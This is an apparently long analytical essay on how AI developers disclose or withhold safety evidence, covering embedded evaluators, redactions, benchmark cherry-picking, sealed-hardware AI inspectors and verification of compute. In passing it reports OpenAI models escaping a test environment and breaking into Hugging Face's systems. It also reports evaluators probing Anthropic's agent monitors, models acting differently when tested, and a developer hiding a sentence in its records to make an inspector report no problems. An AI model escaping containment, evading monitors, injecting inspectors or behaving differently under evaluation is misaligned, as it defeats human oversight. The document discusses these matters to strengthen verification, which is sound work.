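Anthropic's risk reports contain some news that a company would not normally want to publish. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. It also judged its own safety less favourably than it had in February. Unraveling could explain these disclosures if readers would have assumed something worse had Anthropic stayed silent. Anthropic may also have expected the facts to come out anyway, since its staff knew them, or it may have thought that the public should know.

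The February report shows why readers need more than a developer's summary of its own evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report's section on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticized the sample size and question wording. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

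The August report is a rare case in which a vague public statement can be compared with the private information behind it. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

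A sceptical reader could have inferred roughly what the private estimate was. People worried about AI that improves itself would prefer a low number, so a company whose estimate was 1.4 would have had reason to say "less than 1.5". "Not yet 2" should therefore suggest a number only slightly below 2. But the reader could not have inferred that Anthropic itself was unsure whether the limit held. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk at the time, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

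### Choosing which scores to show

Benchmark scores are easier to check than risk reports, but a developer can still choose which scores to publish. It can leave out a test its model did badly on, or run the same test many times and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, documented the second practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions privately and make only one public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

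Some of this is ordinary product development, because the best-scoring version may really be the best. But luck raises the top score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose they are, and that chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that enters one version gets the right score on average. The best of three versions will score about 8 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A developer can exaggerate in this way without lying, because the published score is a real result.

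Readers who knew how many versions a developer had tried could allow for the luck. A developer that had tried only one would want to say so, but it would have to prove that it had entered no others. The ranking's operator has a record of every entry and could print the number of private attempts beside each score. Until it does, readers should discount a narrow lead, especially if the developer is known to test many versions. A missing score on a well-known test used on the developer's previous models is also mildly bad news, because the developer almost certainly has the result and running the test reveals no secrets.

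### Letting evaluators inside

The closest AI developers have come to unraveling so far is letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this approach misses important risks because a model can cause harm while a company is using it internally, long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also notes that models may recognize that they are being evaluated.

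*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the new arrangements to a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, but they could not query the model involved.

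In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised them "employee-like" access too. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors.

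The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | What the assessors can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the tools and systems that Anthropic's own risk team uses; staff are encouraged to talk to them as colleagues | Assessments that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
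| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests of their behavior, and transcripts from training | A report on released models only, subject to redaction of non-public information |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

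OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's plans for METR to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

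Access at OpenAI is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

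### What a redaction reveals

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had already shown what an outside evaluator can add and how much a developer may still withhold. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

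Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic let METR say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This kind of silence is easier to interpret than an ordinary refusal to publish. Readers know that the evidence exists, who has seen it, and what they concluded, so Anthropic could not have used the redactions to hide an alarming verdict without METR's cooperation. The redactions mainly prevent anyone else from checking METR's reasoning, which matters because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can reasonably infer that Anthropic thinks its methods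 are worth copying. That is some evidence of strength, though a company would also want to protect methods it wrongly believed were better than its rivals'.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing evidence. In a letter of December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Refusing to show evidence to a small audience can be more telling than refusing to publish it, because fewer people would see the secrets. This refusal is only slightly more telling, since a parliamentary committee is not set up to protect trade secrets the way an evaluator on company premises is.

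Earlier evaluations involved much less redaction. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the group had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. The removed material was mainly details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions to a 2025 report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. Redaction may have increased in 2026 because of the subject, since competitors can learn more from evidence about why a company's research has sped up than from evidence about whether its model would sabotage the work.

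The redaction terms may also have contributed to the gaps. METR began assessing Anthropic's research speed in August, and for that assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The categories it announced in October are much narrower. If METR's next reports under the new terms have equally large gaps, the promise of narrow redactions will have made little difference.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce create two kinds of silence. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A refusal would then be bad news, because OpenAI could easily have confirmed a harmless fact. Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will be silent whether those results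 are excellent or terrible, so its silence will be neutral by Milgrom's definition. A blanket rule agreed in advance protects a developer from the suspicion that case-by-case refusals would arouse. Transluce will still give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Is this unraveling?

Some of what happened resembles what unraveling theory predicts. Anthropic offered more access, its closest rival, OpenAI, promised the same, and critics then judged OpenAI against that promise. If OpenAI had refused, people might well have concluded that it had more to hide than Anthropic. OpenAI has also revealed less than Anthropic, as one would expect if each developer needs only to avoid looking like the worst.

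Admitting evaluators differs from proving a known level of quality, however. The developer in the five-level example knew its level before choosing whether to reveal it, while a company that admits evaluators commits itself before it knows everything they will find, much like one that announces a test in advance. A company that expected terrible findings would be less willing to do this, so the decision is mildly good news. It also makes later silence harder to excuse, because the public knows that an evaluation took place.

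Public pressure explains the timing at least as well as unraveling does. According to NPR, Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the AI field and worries about catastrophe had caught the public's attention. A scandal gives all developers a reason to reassure the public at the same time, whatever their safety records. If unraveling had been the main cause, the developers with the best records should have moved first and the others later, as silence became more damaging. But the company whose models had carried out the attack made its pledge soon after Anthropic did.

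Governments and investors were also putting pressure on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Companies that expect regulation may also prefer to shape the practice before a law does. Anthropic's planned public share sale gave it a further reason, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company's valuation was expected to exceed $2 trillion, and it devoted much of its investor presentation to safety.

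Pressure from investors is consistent with unraveling, because investors are one of the audiences whose scepticism is supposed to drive it. But public anger and expected regulation could produce the same agreements even if nobody drew any conclusion from silence. The better test will be whether developers that stay out end up worse off, for example because they lose customers or pay more to raise money.

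As of early December 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have announced arrangements like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. Google and Meta did, however, give METR access to their most capable internal models, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, for the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

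An outsider should therefore be only a little more suspicious of the companies that have not followed. As an invented example, suppose that half of all developers manage their internal models well, and that 50% of these have let evaluators in, compared with 20% of the rest. A developer without evaluators would then have a 38% chance of being well managed, down from 50%. The practice is only a few months old, so many good companies may not have adopted it yet. Silence after another year would be stronger evidence of poor management, particularly at a company whose chief executive had praised the idea.

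The reaction to the first companies' disclosures may also discourage others. NPR reports that METR's findings on Anthropic prompted both worries about AI that builds its own successors and calls for new regulation of the practice. Investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. A rival with equally striking figures would have to weigh both reactions before letting METR publish.

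Readers should give less weight to a clean verdict from an evaluator that the developer pays and could replace. METR receives no fee from Anthropic and takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

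### Models that anyone can test

Developers have less control over what outsiders learn once a model is on sale. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the research group Epoch AI can test it without the developer's permission. If a developer leaves out its score on a common programming test, these groups can usually supply it, so silence about a released model's everyday abilities soon matters little.

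Releasing a model also provides evidence about rarer dangers, but more slowly. METR was reassured about the model in Anthropic's February report partly because nobody had reported it automating a key field of research. The absence of reports is useful evidence only when many people have had the model for a while and at least some of them would have noticed and said so. It would be weak evidence about a skill users would keep to themselves, such as breaking into computer networks.

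Even after release, customers generally can't test a version of the model without its safeguards, and they can't see whether the company's monitoring works or how often the model misbehaved in training. Silence about these facts deserves more attention than a missing benchmark score. The silence is most suspicious when the developer reported the same information for its previous model, because outsiders then know that the developer can run the test and was once willing to publish the result.

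### Models that nobody outside can test

The Axios report on powerful, hard-to-control internal models shows how little the usual disclosures reveal about a developer's best models. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI cannot run a model that hasn't been released, so outsiders must rely on what employees tell journalists, demonstrations the developer chooses (such as OpenAI's mathematics papers), and anything the embedded evaluators may publish.

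A developer's silence about an unreleased model is poor evidence that no such model exists. Leading developers train new models almost continuously, so each usually has a better model than the one it sells. Silence also doesn't show how much better that model is, since strong and weak developers both have reasons to keep quiet.

Outsiders can use the pace of progress to better estimate how far a company's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving at twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, a model that the company holds back for six months could be ahead of its public models by what used to be a year of progress. This estimate is rough because METR's own was uncertain and other kinds of tasks also matter. Still, the same delay before release may now hide a larger gap than it did at the time of GPT-4.

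Silence about the safety of an unreleased model is more worrying when there is specific evidence of trouble. Before the Axios report, a company that said nothing about controlling its internal models might have had nothing unusual to report. Afterwards, a company with good evidence that its models were under control had an obvious reason to share it. Continued silence would therefore be moderately bad news. It would not be proof of trouble, because convincing evidence of control would be a claim about a maximum and might expose the monitoring that the models are not supposed to evade.

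Deadlines could make some of these silences easier to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December 2026. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. If no report has appeared well after those periods end, the public will know that the evaluators had time to find something. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no end date. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, which would make a missing report informative.

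## What would cheap checking by AI systems change?

Human evaluators can take weeks to answer a few questions about a developer, and they leave remembering things the developer would rather keep private. An AI inspector might avoid both problems. It is an AI system that gets access to a party's models or records to report an agreed verdict to others.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer rewards its model for what the model writes in its step-by-step reasoning, a practice that can teach a model to hide its intentions. The developer's training code contains the answer, along with many methods that rivals would like to copy. The developer might therefore refuse to show the code even if the answer would please the regulator. A cheap and private way to check the code would remove that reason to refuse.

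### How an AI inspector would work

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a capable AI model as the trusted third party in such cases. They start from a puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires could agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two numbers is bigger, and a rule that the model may answer only "first" or "second". Cryptographers solved this puzzle long ago without AI, but their methods need a precise mathematical definition of the question. A language model can answer a question put in ordinary words about messy records, such as the regulator's question about training code.

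*Auditor in a Box*, a post on the forum LessWrong that comes with a working demonstration, describes a procedure in more detail. Combined with Shumailov and colleagues' requirement that the model retain nothing, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the regulator write a plan that names the question, the inspector model, the records it will read and the answers it may give. Both sign the plan.
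2. They load the plan and the inspector into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there, so both sides can check that it is what they agreed on. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer encrypts its code and logs so that only the sealed environment can read them, and sends them in.
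4. The inspector reads the records and reaches a verdict. A short conventional program blocks any output except "yes" or "no".
5. The environment erases its memory. A log keeps the signatures and the verdict but none of the data.

Because a simple program controls the output, the regulator learns at most one yes-or-no answer per run, even if the inspector misbehaves. But twenty answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so the plan should also limit how many questions the regulator can ask. Erasing the memory can also be awkward. Shumailov and colleagues noted that the secure modes of two widely used Nvidia chips had no built-in way to guarantee erasure, so operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on.

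Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that answers questions about private documents. They found that sealing the computer is not enough, because a model can repeat secrets in its answers, so they trained their models to resist this and had a second model check each answer before release. They also made every answer take the same time to produce, since an observer could otherwise learn something from the timing. A yes-or-no verdict avoids most of these leaks, but a regulator that wanted a paragraph of explanation would need such protections.

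These systems are still experimental. Duddu and He's models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). They are small by current standards and may not be good enough to judge a leading developer's training code. The demonstration in *Auditor in a Box* lets anyone sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a real interest in cheating has tried to break it.

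### Attested tests and zero-knowledge proofs

Sealed hardware can also run a fixed test without an AI inspector. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an auditor loads an encrypted test, the developer loads an encrypted model, and the hardware publishes the score with fingerprints of the test and the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute have tried something similar with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the institute tested the model on biology questions without revealing them to Anthropic or seeing the model's weights. Once the questions and the model were in place, the test took less than two hours.

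The computing needed for such tests has fallen a lot. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 for an unprotected model on a graphics chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, protection slows a well-configured model by only 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection can be broken. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays of about 21% to 30% on the older H100 chip.

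A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation as stated, without revealing anything else about the private data involved. Unlike attestation, it does not require trust in a chip maker. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes a lot of computation because it must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that an established system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

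Checking is also getting faster. The fastest system that Xia and colleagues list, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but less certain method, which checks only the values along a path through the network instead of the whole calculation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a way to prove how well a trained model performs on text that an auditor chooses, which takes about 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model.

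| Method | What it can establish | Cost in 2026 | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inspector in sealed hardware | An agreed model gave this verdict on these records | Running the inspector, plus a small charge for protection | Prototypes with small models |
| Attested test run | This model got this score on this test | About 1–3% extra on new chips, more on older ones | Tried with a leading developer; hardware on sale |
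| Zero-knowledge proof | Someone carried out this exact calculation | From a fraction of a second to minutes per short text | Works for models of up to about 31 billion parameters |

Attested test runs are ready for commercial use now. Zero-knowledge proofs may be ready later, but they suit questions that someone can state as a calculation. Only an AI inspector could read a hundred thousand lines of code and judge whether they contain a forbidden practice. People would then have to trust the inspector's judgement as well as the hardware.

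### What cheap checking would do for unraveling

The unraveling argument rests on eight assumptions, and better checking helps with some of them.

| Assumption | Would cheap AI checking supply it? |
|---|---|
| Quality lies on one well-defined scale | Partly: the plan fixes one question, but audiences may care about different ones |
| Sellers have complete, private information about their own quality | Partly: developers can test more, but may still miss what a model can do |
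| Disclosure costs nothing | Mostly for the checking, but not for what the verdict gives away |
| Sellers do not react to one another's disclosures | No |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | No |
| Buyers are all alike | No |
| Buyers have correct expectations about undisclosed quality | Partly: records of past tests would help, if buyers used them |
| The distribution of quality is public knowledge | Yes, if inspectors publish combined results for many developers |

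The biggest change would be a lower cost of disclosure. In the earlier example where leakage made up most of that cost, making checking 90% cheaper still left 51% of developers silent. An AI inspector that retains nothing it reads could also reduce leakage. If leakage fell by 90% as well, only 6% of developers would stay silent.

That is probably too optimistic, because a sealed inspection prevents only leaks from the checking. Competitors can still learn from the verdict what is possible, and the verdict can also alarm a second audience.

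Quick, cheap tests would also make it harder for developers to hide bad results by claiming that they have no evidence. If everyone knows that a standard test takes two hours, few people will believe that a large company never ran it.

### The right model, and no hidden one

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three difficulties in checking another country's AI: testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. Cheap computing alone does not solve any of them.

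A developer could submit one model for testing and use another. A company selling access might submit its best version and serve customers a smaller, cheaper one. A state that wanted to look harmless might submit a weakened model. A fingerprint of the weights can expose the switch, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Under Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, each answer a customer receives comes with a certificate linking it to the tested model. But because any update to the weights also changes the fingerprint, a developer that updates its model every week needs a new test every week, or some way to show that the update made no difference.

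When a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers to check its fingerprint. An inspector would need access to the company's servers, or trustworthy records from them, to compare the model running there with the one that was tested. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design, still schematic, for devices that capture the data passing in and out of a group of AI chips so that inspectors can check it later.

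Even a perfect check of one model does not show that the developer has no stronger one. That doesn't matter if the developer is proving only that it has reached some minimum capability, but a state that promises to build no model above an agreed limit has to account for every building that could house one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones. At known data centres, inspectors can add up the work the chips have done and see whether enough chip time is missing for a forbidden project. If a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their time over a month, the missing 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. Whether that gap is serious depends on how much computing a dangerous project needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that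 earlier research had not worked out where detection fails as dangerous projects need less computing.

An AI inspector cannot find a data centre that nobody has told it about. Finding one depends on chip tracking, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Physical inspections help at known sites and need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

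*Auditor in a Box* suggests that companies could practically combine human evaluation with automated inspections. A human evaluator with broad access works out which questions are worth asking, sets up automated inspections to answer them, and returns from time to time to check that the inspections still cover the systems in use. The inspections provide frequent, cheap evidence that a particular activity is happening, and the evaluator's visits add some evidence that nothing else is happening.

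### Did the tests try hard enough?

AI testers could help a developer show that its model lacks a skill, because they can make far more attempts to draw it out than people can. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a skill the model has, and the attempts are independent. Ten failures would prove little, because ten attempts would all miss the skill 90% of the time. With 300 attempts, that would happen only 5% of the time.

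Inside a sealed environment, an AI tester could also retrain the model to bring out hidden skills, which outsiders normally can't do without the weights. If the tester obtained instructions for a weapon, they could stay inside while only the verdict was released, which would make thorough tests of dangerous skills less risky.

Three hundred attempts by the same AI system are not really independent, and they may all miss a trick that a person or a newer model could find in an afternoon. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Such a test can support only a narrow claim, for example that these testers, using these methods and this much computing power, failed to get help with a weapon in 10,000 attempts.

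That narrow claim is still useful because outsiders can verify it. Developers could compete to report more demanding tests, and a developer that reported only 50 attempts would look worse than one that reported 10,000. Outsiders could also learn how much to trust such results by comparing them with what users manage to do with a model after its release.

### Can both sides trust the inspector?

A developer might hide a sentence in its records telling the inspector to report no problems. Modern models resist many such attempts, and *Auditor in a Box* notes that attackers usually need several tries to find one that works. But a developer can make those tries in private if the inspector is a model that anyone can download. The post suggests approving several models and choosing one at random when the inspection starts, so that the hidden sentence would have to work on all of them.

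Keeping the inspector model secret would make it harder for the inspected party to rehearse, but would give the inspecting party more opportunity to cheat. In a comment on *Auditor in a Box*, one reader imagines a regulator's inspector that falsely reports a violation whenever it finds a valuable trade secret, so that the verdict secretly tells the regulator the trade secret is there. The reader proposes using five models from auditors in five countries and releasing only the majority verdict. If each model had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be below 1%. The real risk would be higher if the companies that trained the models had used similar data or copied one another's methods.

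Two governments could build the AI inspector together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable subjects for joint work (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025), but they also warn that joint projects give each side a chance to plant a backdoor.

The hardware is another weak point. SecurityWeek reports that researchers have shown that a person with physical access to a machine can steal the keys it uses to sign attestations. A developer that runs inspections in its own data centre has that access. The developer probably wouldn't risk its reputation to fake an ordinary test score, but a government might fake a result to hide a weapon.

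Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that today's sealed hardware is good enough for commercial models but may not withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Harack suggests a data centre that both sides guard together. Each state's own machines would record fingerprints of their work as they ran, and the state would later bring the original data to the shared site to be checked against the fingerprints for changes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, likewise separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, which would happen on machines with no outside connection. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

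Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most hardware-based checks until there is substantial progress in research and construction. If so, cheap checking will affect companies well before it affects rival states, because a customer who wants to know a model's score can accept a small chance of fraud, while a government deciding whether to disarm cannot.

### When cheap tests prove less

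A test that is sometimes wrong can become less informative as it gets cheaper. Suppose half of developers are good, meaning their safeguards work, and half are bad. A test passes good developers 95% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If every developer takes it once, 47.5% of all developers are good and pass, and 10% are bad and pass. A developer that passes therefore has an 83% chance of being good.

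Now suppose that each developer can take the test up to five times in private and publish only a pass. Nearly all good developers will pass at least once. A bad developer fails all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least once about 67% of the time. A published pass now means only a 60% chance that the developer is good. If developers had to publish all five results, the same tests would provide much stronger evidence.

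| What outsiders see | Chance that the developer is good |
|---|---|
| A pass, with one try allowed | 83% |
| A pass, with five tries allowed and failures hidden | 60% |
| A pass, with ten tries allowed and failures hidden | 53% |
| Five passes in five published tries | More than 99.9% |
| Four passes in five published tries | 97% |
| Three passes in five published tries | 30% |

Private retries also make silence stronger evidence that a developer is bad. A good developer would fail all five times only once in about three million cases, so a developer with no pass to show is almost certainly bad. All the good developers and most of the bad ones would publish a pass. The market would therefore seem to have unraveled almost completely, but the passes would barely help outsiders tell good developers from bad ones.

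An expensive test would not have this problem. Suppose a developer's income equals the probability outsiders assign to its being good, and each try costs 0.25. A bad developer would not take the test, because it would be paying 0.25 for a 20% chance of earning at most 1. Good developers would still take it, and a pass would prove that a developer was good. The fee works like education in Spence's model, because a bad developer needs more tries on average to pass. If AI makes the test almost free, the fee no longer deters bad developers.

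In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender that publicly commits to one experiment, whose result everyone sees. The sender can then run more experiments in private, up to a limit that only it knows, and disclose whichever results it likes. If the receiver knew the limit, the sender could run uninformative experiments until it reached the limit and disclose them all, which would prove that it was hiding no bad results. It would then do as well as if it could commit to running no extra experiments. If the receiver is too unsure of the limit, the sender may not be able to do that well in any equilibrium.

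The test of safeguards shows how this uncertainty hurts honest developers. Suppose half of developers can take the test once and half can take it five times, and outsiders can't tell which is which. A pass then means a 69% chance that the safeguards are good. For a developer that passed on its only try, the chance is 83%, but the developer can't prove that it had no other tries.

Dai and colleagues find that the harm also depends on whether the sender could gain by showing more. A regulator that can only approve or reject a model gives a developer no reason to run further tests after one wins approval, but customers who pay more as they become more confident always give it a reason to keep testing and publish the good results. Even without a perfect record of attempts, if outsiders are nearly certain how many experiments the sender can run, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does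 almost as well as if it could commit in advance.

A law that requires developers to report every attempt may not be enough. Dai and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials in which only about 41% of the trials required to report results within a year had done so. A better method is to make unrecorded attempts difficult. If the test questions exist only inside a sealed environment, developers have to run the test there, and the environment can log each attempt with the model's fingerprint. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives another reason to keep the questions secret. Developers who knew them could train a model to do badly, or to behave safely, only on those questions.

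The fingerprints would also help readers interpret a pass that followed several failures, because they would show whether the developer had changed the model in between. A change might have fixed a real problem, but if the model was the same, the pass was probably luck. Developers could still practise on their own questions, so the log would not record everything they knew before the official test.

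All these figures are based on the assumption that chance errors are independent from one run to the next. If a test has a fixed blind spot, a bad developer that benefits from it will pass every time. Hidden retries then do no extra harm, but five published passes are no better as evidence than one. Outsiders would learn more from five different tests than from the same test run five times.

### Shopping for a lenient inspector

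A developer can also improve its chances by choosing who inspects it. Suppose that two inspectors both pass 95% of good developers, but the strict one passes 5% of bad developers and the lenient one passes 50%. If certificates don't show who issued them, bad developers will all choose the lenient inspector, and a developer with a certificate will have a 66% chance of being good. If certificates do show the issuer and outsiders know which inspector is strict, good developers will choose the strict one so that people don't mistake them for bad ones. A certificate from the lenient inspector will then suggest that its holder is bad, and that inspector will lose its customers. Unraveling can therefore discipline inspectors as well as developers, but only if outsiders know how strict each inspector is.

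AI makes it harder to know how reliable an inspector is, because a small change in the model or the prompt creates a new inspector. While negotiating a plan with the regulator, a developer could privately test hundreds of prompts on its own records and then propose the one that gave the best verdict. That prompt might look reasonable to the regulator. One defence is for the developer to lock its records before anyone chooses the inspector and the exact prompt. Both would then be drawn at random from an approved list. Inspectors should also have a public record of how often they have passed models with known faults.

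Cheaper inspections would not by themselves improve inspectors' incentives. A company that sells inspections to developers may lose business if it is strict, and as the earlier work on certifiers showed, it may also profit by leaving the public unsure which developers have taken its test. AI developers may build the most capable inspectors, and they would then be judging their own products or their competitors'. Duddu and He used a checking model from a different company than the models it supervised, to avoid bias in their evaluation.

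When two countries agree to weapons inspections, they rarely let the inspected side choose the inspector. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification arrangements in agreements between two countries, and in 58 of them the countries inspected each other. A rival has good reason to look hard for violations but may also be too ready to find them, so the inspected side needs a way to contest a false alarm without opening its records.

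*Auditor in a Box* proposes letting a wrongly accused developer submit a correction or a follow-up question, which the inspector would consider inside the sealed environment. For example, the inspector might have mistaken a product's internal name for the name of a public figure. The public log would record every rejected appeal, so a developer that kept changing its story until it passed would leave a record of its failed attempts.

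## Why might a rival hide strength it could prove, and can conditional disclosure change that?

A trusted inspection is useless if the side with the secret refuses it. A weak state has an obvious reason to refuse. In some crises a strong state also has a reason to refuse, even though proof of its strength would prevent a war.

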